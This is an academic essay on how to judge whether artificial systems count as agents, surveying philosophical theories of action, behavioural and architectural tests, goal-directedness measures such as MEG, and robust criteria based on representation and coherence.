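# How to Judge Whether an Artificial System Is an Agent: Causal Autonomy and Independence from the Immediate Situation

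## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine is an agent

An agent is a system that acts. Human beings are the standard example, many philosophers now add other animals, and engineers use the word freely for software. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook of artificial intelligence defines the field as the study of agents, meaning things that receive percepts from an environment and perform actions. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, points out that the book never defends this starting point. In the broadest sense, anything that affects something else acts on it, as acid acts on metal. Agents in this sense are nearly everywhere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* observes. Philosophers usually use "agency" more narrowly, for the capacity to do things, and above all to do them intentionally.

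Whether a machine is an agent affects how we predict its behavior, since a system that pursues a goal may find another route when something blocks its usual one, while a system that merely responds will not. It also affects who is responsible, because operators and builders must answer for actions that really began with them. Agency also bears on moral status. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) bases its strongest case that existing AI systems have wellbeing on systems that plan from beliefs and desires.

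When a woman raises her hand to greet a friend, she is doing something. If a magnetic pulse to her brain makes the same hand go up in a laboratory, the movement may look the same, but it is something that happens to her. Wong draws a similar distinction for machines, between an output that a system produces through what it has learned and one that comes from a glitch in the circuit. But as Wong says, being able to tell the two outputs apart does not make the learned one an action in any substantial sense. We can also tell a washing machine running its programme from one breaking down, yet few people would call the wash something the machine did in the way the woman raised her hand to her friend.

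Wong separates the question of whether a given piece of behaviour is something the system did from the question of whether the system can do anything at all. Philosophers of action have spent nearly all their effort on the first question, because their examples were healthy adult humans, whose status as agents nobody doubted. With a machine, we have to ask first whether it can act at all, though answering that takes some idea of what an action would be.

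The grammar of a sentence doesn't show whether its subject is an agent. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) gives three situations in which "I spilled the coffee" is true. I may spill it on purpose. I may mean to empty the cup but think it holds tea. Or you may jiggle my hand, in which case the spilling is not my action. Davidson argues that in the first two cases I was doing *something* intentionally, if only emptying the cup. His rule is that a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under some description.

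### The standard theory of action

That rule leaves open what makes an action intentional. Davidson's answer became the basis of the standard theory of action. On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a *pro attitude* towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. *Pro attitude* is his catch-all term for wants, urges, principles and passing whims. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it. The want and the belief are together his reason, because they show what counted in favour of flipping the switch from his point of view, and they also cause him to flip it.

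Davidson insisted that a reason must cause the action it explains, because a person can have a reason for an action and yet perform it for a different reason. Suppose James wants to please his mother and knows that going to church would please her, but goes for the music. His wish to please her fits what he did but isn't why he did it. Davidson was arguing against philosophers who thought that a reason explains an action only by placing it in an intelligible pattern. He objected that such a pattern doesn't account for the "because" in saying that someone acted because of a reason. The objection applies at least as strongly to machines, since a description in terms of goals can fit a machine's behaviour whether or not anything inside the machine is a goal or causes anything.

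In 1963 Davidson thought that a theory of action needed only pro attitudes and beliefs, and that "the intention with which he did it" did not refer to a state of any kind. He later gave this up because someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never start. There is then no action for the intention to be an aspect of, yet the person is in some state that she would not be in without the plan.

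Michael Bratman argued more fully in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions differ from desires. A desire only inclines a person to act, so someone who wants cake and goes without it has done nothing odd. But someone who intends to catch the early train, has not changed her mind, and stays in bed has failed by her own standards. Intentions also stay in force until there is a reason to reconsider them, and they lead to further intentions, such as setting an alarm and buying a ticket. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of action now widely accept that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires. If so, a program could have an accurate picture of the world and a score for every outcome, yet have no mechanism for choosing one plan and keeping to it.

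The worst problem for the theory is its idea of causation. A saboteur at a party wants to distract the guests, believes that dropping his wine glass will do it, and intends to drop it. The intention makes him so nervous that his hand shakes and the glass falls. He had the right mental states and they caused the right movement, but he did not drop the glass on purpose. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Davidson's example is a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. The chain can also deviate outside the body. A nephew driving to his uncle's house to murder him runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew was at least acting when he drove into his uncle, whereas the climber did not act at all.

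The obvious fix is to require that the states cause the movement "in the right way". Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is. Philosophers have since offered several proposals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia still describes the problem as the theory's most serious and persistent.

Suppose a controller computes a plan to open a valve, the computation heats the circuit board, and the heat makes a relay stick, which opens the valve. The plan caused the valve to open, but it would be strange to say that the controller opened it. Whether a machine acted therefore depends both on whether a state inside it caused the output and on whether that state worked through the machinery that normally turns plans into movements.

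### Two tests

Philosophers built the standard theory of agency around human beings. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that this starting point makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. But two of the theory's ideas do not depend on the full set of human mental capacities. The first is that a person's beliefs and wants are inside her, and the second is that they remain when the things they concern are out of sight. We can test a machine for each of these features separately.

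To ask about a system's *causal autonomy* is to ask to what extent its own internal states cause its actions, as opposed to its present inputs or another party. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), which tries to quantify such causes in simulated agents, suggests a strict definition of an agent as a system that maintains its own causal borders and can perform actions that originate within them.

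The question behind *decoupling* is whether stored states let a system act on more than what is in front of it. A stored state is an internal condition that outlasts the input that produced it and can affect later actions. Some stored states are beliefs, which have the function of representing how things are, and some are goals, which have the function of specifying how things are to be. Decoupling loosens the link between the current stimulus (the input a system receives at the moment of acting) and the response. It requires stored states that can be used in many situations and for many actions.

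A system can have either property with very little of the other. Take a toy robot that reverses direction whenever its internal clock completes a cycle. Nothing in the room makes it turn. The state of the clock does, so the turn comes from within, but that state stands for nothing outside the robot and could not help it do anything except turn. Now take a delivery robot with a detailed street map, whose operator writes a new destination and a new list of road closures into its memory every night. By day it steers towards an address that its cameras cannot see and avoids closures it has never met, which is a good deal of decoupling. Yet the operator settles every trip, and would have got a different trip by writing something different. (A builder who fixes a machine's goals once, at the factory, is a harder case, since upbringing and evolution stand behind human wants too.)

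### Five systems

Five systems cover most of the range over which people disagree.

The simplest case is a thermostat. A temperature-sensitive switch completes a heating circuit when the room is colder than the set temperature and breaks it when the room is warm enough. The device holds one setting, which a resident chose, and keeps no record of earlier readings. It can only turn the heating on or off.

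The next example is a program that learns to play a game by trial and reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of learning as a loop. The program makes a move, the game returns a new position and a reward, and over many such rewards the program builds up a *policy*, a rule that assigns a move to each position. The learning is *model-free* if the program stores only how good each move has been. In a common version, it keeps a score for every move in every position. After each move, it shifts that move's score a little towards the reward just received plus the best score available in the new position, which is usually discounted slightly because that part of the payoff lies in the future. Over thousands of games, the scores of moves that led up to wins rise, starting with the last moves and spreading to earlier ones. To play,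 the program looks up the current position and takes the move with the highest score, without any stored record of what a move leads to.

A planner stores a model of the world that holds, for each position and move, the position that follows and the reward that comes with it. Before acting, the planner uses the model to try out sequences of moves several steps long, then picks the one with the best predicted result. If a door in the game world locks, one correction to the model changes every plan that went through the door, whereas the model-free player has to keep bumping into it until its scores for going that way fall.

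The fourth system is a language model answering one prompt. A language model is a network that takes text and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Software picks a piece, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text until the answer is complete. van Duijn and colleagues write the whole process as a function,

f(p) → a,

from a prompt *p* to an answer *a*. Training has already fixed the network's parameters and answering does not change them, so nothing carries over from one call to the next. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software around it feeds the earlier turns back in, within the limits of the *context window*, the text the model can take into account when it produces its next output. What counts as the current stimulus here is open to dispute. If it is everything in the context window, then the only stored states are the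 trained parameters. If it is only the newest piece of text, then the words the model has already produced begin to look like a short-lived memory.

A language agent is the same kind of model running in a loop. The surrounding software, called the scaffold (van Duijn and colleagues call it the harness), builds each prompt, passes the model's commands to tools, and puts the results into the next prompt, without a person stepping in. Suppose the task is to keep a website running. The scaffold sends the model the task, the contents of a notes file and the latest error log. The model produces a command to restart a server and a line for the notes file. The scaffold runs the command, saves the line and starts again, so a note from Monday can change what happens on Friday even though the model itself has kept nothing. Reflexion, a design van Duijn and colleagues describe, uses separate prompts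 for acting, scoring the result and writing advice on how to improve, and the scaffold stores the advice for later attempts. The main example in *AI Wellbeing* is a group of characters in a simulated town, Smallville, that observe, reflect and plan. Each character's software uses a language model to form a plan from the character's beliefs and desires.

Some researchers would draw the line between these last two systems. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) does not count stateless systems or basic chatbots as agents. It requires an agent to have lasting, measurable effects on an environment and to pursue goals in several planned steps. A language agent with memory files can meet these requirements. But someone else may specify the goals, so a system could qualify with very little causal autonomy. The proposal is in effect much closer to a test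 of decoupling than of causal autonomy.

### Judging by behaviour and judging by architecture

Wong distinguishes two ways of gathering evidence for either test. In the behavioural approach, the investigator watches the system, perhaps interacts with it, and considers whether it behaves as though it were acting, much as a field biologist might study an unknown species. Examples include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's, and Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the architectural approach, the investigator works more like a physiologist. She starts from systems that are clearly agents, finds out what internal organisation gives them the capacity to act, and looks for something similar in the machine.

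Judging by behaviour can lead people to see too many agents. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944 that people see agency even in geometric figures moving on a flat surface. Conversation is a stronger test, but in a 2024 experiment by Jones and Bergen, people took the language model GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans. Wong does not think such results settle whether the model is an agent. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) reports a clearer case, in which simulated creatures look to an observer as if they behave with intention, but some do not even meet the paper's conditions for being causal entities separate from their environment. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) adds that the behavioural approach risks being circular. If outward behaviour is the only evidence of agency, it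 becomes the definition of agency, and calling a good enough imitation an agent can no longer be a mistake.

The architectural approach errs in the other direction. An investigator who takes adult humans as her model will look for language and reasoning, and one who takes animals will look for something like a central nervous system. Either may reject a machine only because it is built differently. Wong asks whether any reasons, independent of these familiar examples, show that some architectures could not support agency, and holds that without such reasons we are not entitled to exclude them.

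He concludes that investigators need both kinds of evidence, but he treats an unsuitable architecture as more or less disqualifying. If a system met strict behavioural criteria and investigators then found that nothing inside it could plausibly support agency, people would surely stop calling it an agent. That seems right for a puppet, but it is less secure for an unfamiliar machine, because the investigator has to know which architectures can support agency, and she is likely to judge by the ones she already knows.

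Behavioural evidence is also much more informative when the investigator can intervene. After enough practice, the model-free player and the planner may make the same moves in game after game, so the investigator can't tell them apart by watching. The investigator could tell them apart by examining their internal workings, or by locking a door and seeing which one changes its route at once.

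## Criteria that ask only for a useful description

An investigator who cannot tell the model-free player from the planner by watching them may decide that she doesn't need to, because both play as if they wanted to win and she can predict both on that assumption. A *deflationary criterion* of agency follows similar reasoning. A system meets it if a description in terms of goals fits the system's behaviour or usefully predicts it. A *robust criterion* also requires a certain internal organisation, such as real representations of goals. Deflationary criteria vary considerably in how much they require of the behaviour, and the loosest come from computer science.

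### Definitions from computer science

Russell and Norvig's chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. For a robot, these are cameras and motors, and for a program, they are the keystrokes it receives and the files it writes. Almost everything meets this definition, and Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that every program is an agent if the environment is whatever supplies its input and takes its output.

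As Russell and Norvig point out, their definition of an agent lets us say that a pocket calculator chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =". This breadth is less damaging than it sounds, because they call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". On their view, the description of the calculator isn't false, but it hardly helps us understand the device.

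Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that separates agents from other programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting changes what it will sense later. The agenda can be one that a designer built in, so "its own" adds little to the definition. A payroll program is not an agent, because its output does not normally affect its later input, and after one run it sits idle until someone calls it again. A thermostat qualifies, because the heating it turns on changes its next reading. Franklin and Graesser accept this result as the kind of oddity that any definition produces in borderline cases. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its surroundings, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark.

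A language agent that looks after a website easily qualifies under this definition, since restarting a server changes the next error log it reads. A language model answering one prompt looks more like the payroll program. But if we treat the text so far as the model's environment, each piece of text it produces changes its next input until the answer ends.

In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) define a "weak notion of agency" by four properties. *Autonomy* means that the system works without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state. *Social ability* means that it interacts with other agents through some communication language. *Reactivity* means that it responds in good time to changes in its environment, and *pro-activeness* means that it also takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

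The thermostat does not qualify here because it has nobody to communicate with and no initiative. But social ability seems irrelevant to whether a thing acts, and it is easy to add. Franklin and Graesser wondered whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language would qualify. Pro-activeness is more relevant, but it means goal-directed behaviour, which is what we wanted a test for. In their course slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) call the simplest cases trivial agents because the decisions they make are trivial.

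*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines agency relative to a *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features an observer chooses to observe. At that level, a system is an agent if it is interactive (a stimulus changes its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

The same machine can therefore pass at one level and fail at another. If we observe only the model-free player's moves over a thousand games, its rule for responding to a given position changes, so it is adaptable. If we also observe its table of scores and the formula that updates them, it is not adaptable, because the formula never changes and the apparent change of rule is an ordinary change of state. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) develops this point by separating the user's level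 from the designer's. A user may be unable to tell a person from a machine that runs on a table nobody can modify, but the designer can see the table.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, start from the same three criteria but read them much more strictly, and conclude that AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium. They treat autonomy as a degree of self-determination, which a system that optimises somebody else's objective lacks. This turns a deflationary criterion into a robust one. They also argue that language models cannot learn from experience as it happens. That is true of the bare network, but a language agent with a notes file does change its behaviour with experience, at any level of abstraction that counts the file as part of the system.

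### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's philosophy of mind explains why behaviour should be enough, which none of these definitions does. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its physical state and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, we use its purpose and assume that it works, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent.

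Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) sets out the procedure. We decide to treat the thing as rational. Given its situation and purpose, we work out which beliefs it ought to have, and then which desires. We then predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

When a chess program's opponent leaves a queen undefended, the program's input includes the position, so it ought to believe that it can capture the queen. Its purpose is to win, so it ought to want the queen. We therefore predict that it will capture the queen. Anyone who plays chess can make this prediction in a second without seeing the code, whereas predicting the move from the voltages in the chip would take an enormous calculation.

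Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions of behaviour. He denied that this makes beliefs convenient fictions, most fully in *Real Patterns* (1991), which compares beliefs to a pattern in a grid of black and white dots. We can describe the grid by listing every dot. If the dots form a row of black squares with a few specks out of place, we can also say "a row of black squares" and list the specks, which takes far fewer words. Dennett says the pattern is real if such a shorter description exists, whether or not anybody has noticed it.

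Behaviour contains patterns that a purely physical description can miss. A stockbroker who decides to buy five hundred shares might telephone, type an order or walk across the room. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict her every movement from physics alone. They would still miss that many different movements would have led to the same purchase, which someone who knows what she wants can see at once.

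Dennett also asked why a lectern in a lecture hall should not count. We could credit it with believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. But we could already predict that without the intentional stance, so we have no reason to adopt it for the lectern.

Sometimes two observers attribute different beliefs to a system and predict its behavior equally well, each making different mistakes. Dennett held that no further fact then settles which of them is right. Many philosophers find that hard to reconcile with the claim that beliefs are real, and even harder to reconcile with Davidson's point that a reason must cause the action it explains.

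### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns Dennett's idea into an experiment, starting from his view that agents are moved by reasons. If a firm sets a price because it brings the most profit, the firm would change that price on learning that customers had become more sensitive to price. But a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

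Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It heads left or right over ice, reaching the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slipping to the opposite one with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that heads right has a 0.70 chance of finding the cheese, because it can reach the right square and find it there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or slip left and find it there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). A mouse that heads left has a 0.30 chance.

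The experimenter now changes the ice or the cheese, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out.

| Chance of not slipping | Chance the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese, heading right | Chance of cheese, heading left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In the last case, the ice is so slippery that the mouse does best by heading away from where the cheese probably is. A mouse that switches to the left in both new situations is responding to the consequences of its choice.

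Further interventions show which consequence the mouse is after. If the experimenter stops its chance of getting cheese from depending on where it ends up, changes in the ice no longer affect its choice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If she instead makes its position independent of its choice, neither the ice nor the cheese affects what it chooses, as we would expect if it had been choosing for the sake of the result. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to label each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best policy open to them, which real animals and machines often don't.

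The thermostat fails because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most systems that learn by reward, since the policy is fixed once training stops, but training in a different world would have produced a different policy. A planner that corrects its own model from what it observes passes on its own.

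How much of a system's history to include depends partly on where the system begins and ends. The choice of variables also matters. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of her model of the mouse, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as its goal.

### How much does a goal help to predict it?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. The score measures how much better we predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it picks among its options at random. A system can pursue a goal clumsily, so the prediction has to allow for any level of skill. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that would achieve that much success, to avoid assuming anything beyond the goal and the skill.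 Entropy is a measure of randomness, so they call the score *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

For a single choice among *n* options it is

MEG = the maximum over β of E[ ln P(d | s) − ln(1/n) ].

Here *d* is the option chosen, *s* is what the system observes, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. P(d | s) is the predicted probability of *d*, which is proportional to exp(β × the expected value of *d* for the goal). At β = 0 all options are predicted to be equally likely, and as β increases, the option that best serves the goal gets a higher predicted probability.

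In a version of the mouse example without ice, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, which requires a β of ln 2. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Blind guessing between the two options gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, about 0.19.

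A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. A high score therefore means that the result is not accidental, whether the mouse reaches the cheese or avoids it.

We can do the same calculation for a mouse that always turns right. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but the cheese is on the right only half the time, so supposing that the mouse wants cheese (or wants to avoid it) predicts no better than guessing, and the mouse scores 0. If we suppose instead that it wants to be on the right, it scores 0.69. The result depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator considers. MacDermott and colleagues note that if we allow goals that concern only a system's own actions, every system without randomness gets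 the top score. Even the lectern would then count as wanting to do whatever it does. For the same reason, they say, scoring a language model on the text it outputs would tell us little.

MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the player towards it. The best policy scored 37.8 when there was one goal square and 18.9 when there were four. Having four goal squares makes the goal easier, so more policies do well at it, and success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. They therefore treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a low score may only mean that nobody considered the right goal.

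The measure also distinguishes poorly between ends and means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as for the distant one. The experiments in *Discovering Agents* can distinguish the two, as they did with the mouse's position and the cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues object that this earlier method requires someone to mark in advance which variables set how the world works, and that it gives opposite verdicts on essentially the same model with and without such marks.

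### Does it let in too much?

A critic can use the thermostat as a counterexample to MEG. Suppose its readings are "cold" and "warm", its options are "on" and "off", and its goal is a comfortable room. The thermostat always switches to the option that serves the goal, so it scores 0.69 on every reading, the same as the perfect mouse. MEG adds up scores over successive choices, so over a thousand readings the thermostat could score about 693, far more than the best player in the cliff grid. The critic says that if a temperature-sensitive switch is an agent, the word "agent" no longer distinguishes doing something from having something happen.

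Dennett was willing to call the thermostat an agent of the most minimal sort. We can credit it with a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but they have very little content, since the same state would be a "belief" about water if the switch were wired to a water tank. As we add more sensors, more ways of heating the room and some means of ordering fuel, we could move the device into fewer other situations and have its states still make sense. Eventually the device plainly represents its surroundings, but Dennett saw no point at which representation suddenly began.

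I find a different part of his view more persuasive against the critic, namely that the intentional stance has to earn its place.

The rule "on when cold, off when warm" already predicts everything the thermostat does, so attributing a goal to it does not improve the prediction. Nobody has a rule that short for the chess program. MEG does not capture this difference because it compares predictions based on the goal only with random guessing. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier made a comparison closer to Dennett's. MacDermott and colleagues describe that work as inferring whether an observed system is an agent or "just a device".

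The definition in *Discovering Agents* excludes the thermostat, but it may also exclude too much else. Russell and Norvig describe the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check it, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. In this routine, she is like the thermostat with the rewired heater, and evolution did the adapting. Anyone who thinks the wasp is still doing something when she drags the caterpillar will want a looser test.

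### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could talk as well as a person for, say, an hour, just by looking up its replies. Programmers first write down every sensible conversation that could fit into that time. When a judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and again prints the next one. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, since all the intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

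He was arguing against a behavioural account of intelligence, but his example also applies to agency if the table lists sensible actions instead of remarks. A description in terms of goals would fit the machine's behaviour as well as it fits anyone's, although the machine only looks up the next line and never compares one outcome with another.

Russell and Norvig distinguish the *agent function*, a table of what a system would do after every possible history of inputs, from the *agent program*, which is whatever produces that behaviour inside the machine. Very different programs can have the same function, and a deflationary criterion depends only on the function.

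The usual reply, which Dennett among others gave, is that the table could not exist. Russell and Norvig's simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so it has four possible inputs. Its one-line program tells it to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. A table with a row for every possible history over a lifetime of 1,000 steps would need about 10^602 rows, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A table for conversation would be far larger. So if a real machine keeps behaving sensibly in a rich environment, it must work out its actions in some more compact way. Dennett did not make internal representations a condition of having beliefs, but he expected that where the intentional stance works, we will be able to interpret some of the system's inner states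 as representations.

This reply gives a good reason to treat behaviour as evidence of what is inside a system, but it doesn't show that agency consists in the behaviour, so Block's objection stands to that extent. The reply is also weaker in small worlds. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so a model-free player can actually store a score for every move in each of them, and it may choose the same moves as a planner.

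Changing the consequences of the moves would expose that table, at least once its learning had stopped, but not Block's. His table has a line for every history, including those in which the mouse has kept slipping the wrong way. If the programmers filled in those lines sensibly, the machine will change course exactly as the definition in *Discovering Agents* requires, and only someone who opens it can find out how it does this. Kenton and colleagues could still say that the goal-directedness came from the process that created the table, which is close to Block's own diagnosis.

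### What passing the test entitles us to

If a description in terms of goals fits a system well, we are justified in using it to predict what the system will do, even without a theory of how the system works inside. For example, if we describe a delivery robot as trying to reach an address, we can predict that closing one road won't be enough to stop it, because it will look for another route.

Even so, the predictions are reliable only in situations like those where the description has already worked. A mouse that has always found cheese in the right-hand corner may be seeking the cheese or the corner, and its past behaviour does not show which. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score shares this weakness, and suggest that experiments that change the environment might distinguish true goals from ones that merely happened to fit the behaviour. They add that examining a network's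 internal mechanisms could work even better, though in 2024 they thought behavioural methods were more practical.

A successful prediction also does not explain Davidson's "because" or settle whether the robot or the operator who loaded its destination is responsible for the trip. Christian List's conditions for intentional agency, like the argument in *AI Wellbeing*, rely on states that represent the world and states that motivate action. An investigator has to examine how a machine's behaviour comes about to find out whether it has such states.

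## Criteria that require a certain internal organisation

Block objected that his look-up machine lacked the internal workings its conversation suggested. A robust criterion has to specify what internal workings an agent needs. One answer is that an agent needs representations, which are internal states that stand for how things are or how they are to be, and that guide what it does. The other is that an agent has to keep itself in existence, as a living cell does, because only then can anything go well or badly for it. A chess program may well have representations but does nothing to keep itself in existence, whereas a bacterium keeps itself in existence but may have no representations.

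### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) wanted a notion of agency that might matter morally. They define *robust agency* as the ability to pursue goals through a particular set of cognitive states and processes. They set aside the broad senses in which a thermostat, or a simple program that learns noughts and crosses, is an agent, and they distinguish three levels of robust agency.

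An *intentional* agent has states that represent what is, what ought to be and what to do, and these states work together to turn perception into behaviour. A *reflective* agent can also form attitudes towards its own attitudes, and accept or reject them. A *rational* agent can in addition consider whether its attitudes and actions are justified, and adopt principles as rules of conduct. A smoker who wants a cigarette, knows where to buy one and sets off for the shop is an intentional agent. She is also reflective if she wishes she didn't want the cigarette, and rational if she goes on to decide that nobody should smoke around children and holds herself to that.

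Even the lowest level requires a good deal more than a useful description. The mouse that always ran to the cheese got a perfect score for goal-directedness regardless of what was going on in its head. To count as an intentional agent, it would need one internal state for where the cheese is and another for the goal of getting it. Among the five example systems, the planner seems to have both, in its model of the game and the rewards it attaches to positions. The model-free player has only its scores, and each move's score combines what the move leads to with how good that outcome is.

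Long and colleagues leave open whether beliefs and desires require consciousness. On one view, a state is a belief if its function is to represent how things are. On another, having a belief must also feel like something. Anyone who judges a machine's agency by its beliefs and desires has to choose between these views first, because experiments can show what function a state has but not whether it feels like anything.

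### Modelling what an action would lead to

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, proposes that a single property makes something an agent. This property is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, which means representing what would happen if one took a given action. He calls it *super-explanatory* because it is meant to account for the other features that agents share. Members of a *functional kind* share a way of working, whatever they are made of, so he can allow for artificial agents as well as natural ones.

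This criterion is close to the definition in *Discovering Agents*, which requires that a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Here the system must also represent those effects. Block's table could pass the earlier test, but it fails this one because it never represents an outcome. The thermostat and the model-free player also fail, and the planner passes easily.

People often act without thinking about outcomes, as when they brake at a red light. This is consistent with the criterion, which requires only the ability to consider outcomes. A driver who brakes from habit could still have considered what would happen if she drove on. Simple animals are a harder case, because they may lack this ability and yet seem to do things.

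Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, avoid the problem by requiring several capacities, each of which comes in degrees. An agent represents its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it. It has goals, or some other way of valuing results. It can combine these to assign an expected value to each behaviour, then choose one. It can plan a sequence of actions, monitor its progress, and learn from the difference between what it expected and what happened. It can do all this more or less without outside control. Chai and Railton call agency a functional kind because these seven capacities work together to let a system pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances.

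Each system then has an *agential profile* that depends on how far it has each capacity. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef. A grain of sand might follow the same path, but only because the current carried it. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and switch itself on when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva or the vacuum cleaner is an agent, provided we keep its limits in mind.

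Profiles are useful for comparing systems that don't fall on a single scale. The model-free player learns from every reward but cannot plan, while a planner with a fixed model plans well but learns nothing, so neither is simply more of an agent than the other. Some philosophers, including Fred Dretske and Patrick Butlin, consider learning much more central to agency.

Chai and Railton's "autonomy" is weaker than causal autonomy. A driverless taxi that can find its own way through traffic has it, even though the passenger chose the destination. They say that people still set most of the goals of present AI systems, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) makes the bolder claim that agentic AI can represent, evaluate and revise its own goals. That would take a machine some way towards the reflective level.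 But a language agent that gives up on restarting one server and tries another has only revised a sub-goal. The comparison with the smoker would be fair only if the agent reconsidered whether to keep the website running at all.

### Shea on coherence

All these accounts concern how a system pursues a goal. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Nicholas Shea (2026) argues that they leave out how the system's goals fit together. Shea starts with two views of representation. Instrumentalists such as Dennett hold that a system has goals and beliefs if it shows a certain pattern of behaviour, while realists hold that goals and beliefs are real internal states that enter into the system's calculations.

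An instrumentalist does not need to add coherence as a separate requirement for agency. Shea uses *coherence* to mean, roughly, that an agent does not undermine with one action what it was trying to achieve with another. If a system's actions kept cancelling each other out, they would not form the kind of pattern that justifies attributing goals to it.

The realist has no such guarantee, because realists attribute representations one at a time. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, mentions the edge detectors in computational models of vision. Whether a state represents an edge depends on factors such as how it responds to edges and how later processing uses it. Sprevak and Fallon make the general point in *Intro to the Symposium* that whether a system contains one representation is largely independent of whether it contains another. A system could therefore have any number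 of real goals and be very good at working out how to achieve each one, yet achieve none because they keep interfering with one another.

Shea gives the example of eating at a buffet, where he wants food but also wants his friends to think well of him, so he doesn't gorge himself. To behave coherently, he has to weigh the two goals against each other in a fairly stable way. If he sacrificed his reputation for food one moment and did the reverse the next, he would undermine himself both times. He concludes that a realist account of agency should include mechanisms for coherence as well as mechanisms for pursuing goals. He treats both as matters of degree, and thinks coherence becomes harder to achieve as the ways of choosing and controlling behaviour become more complex.

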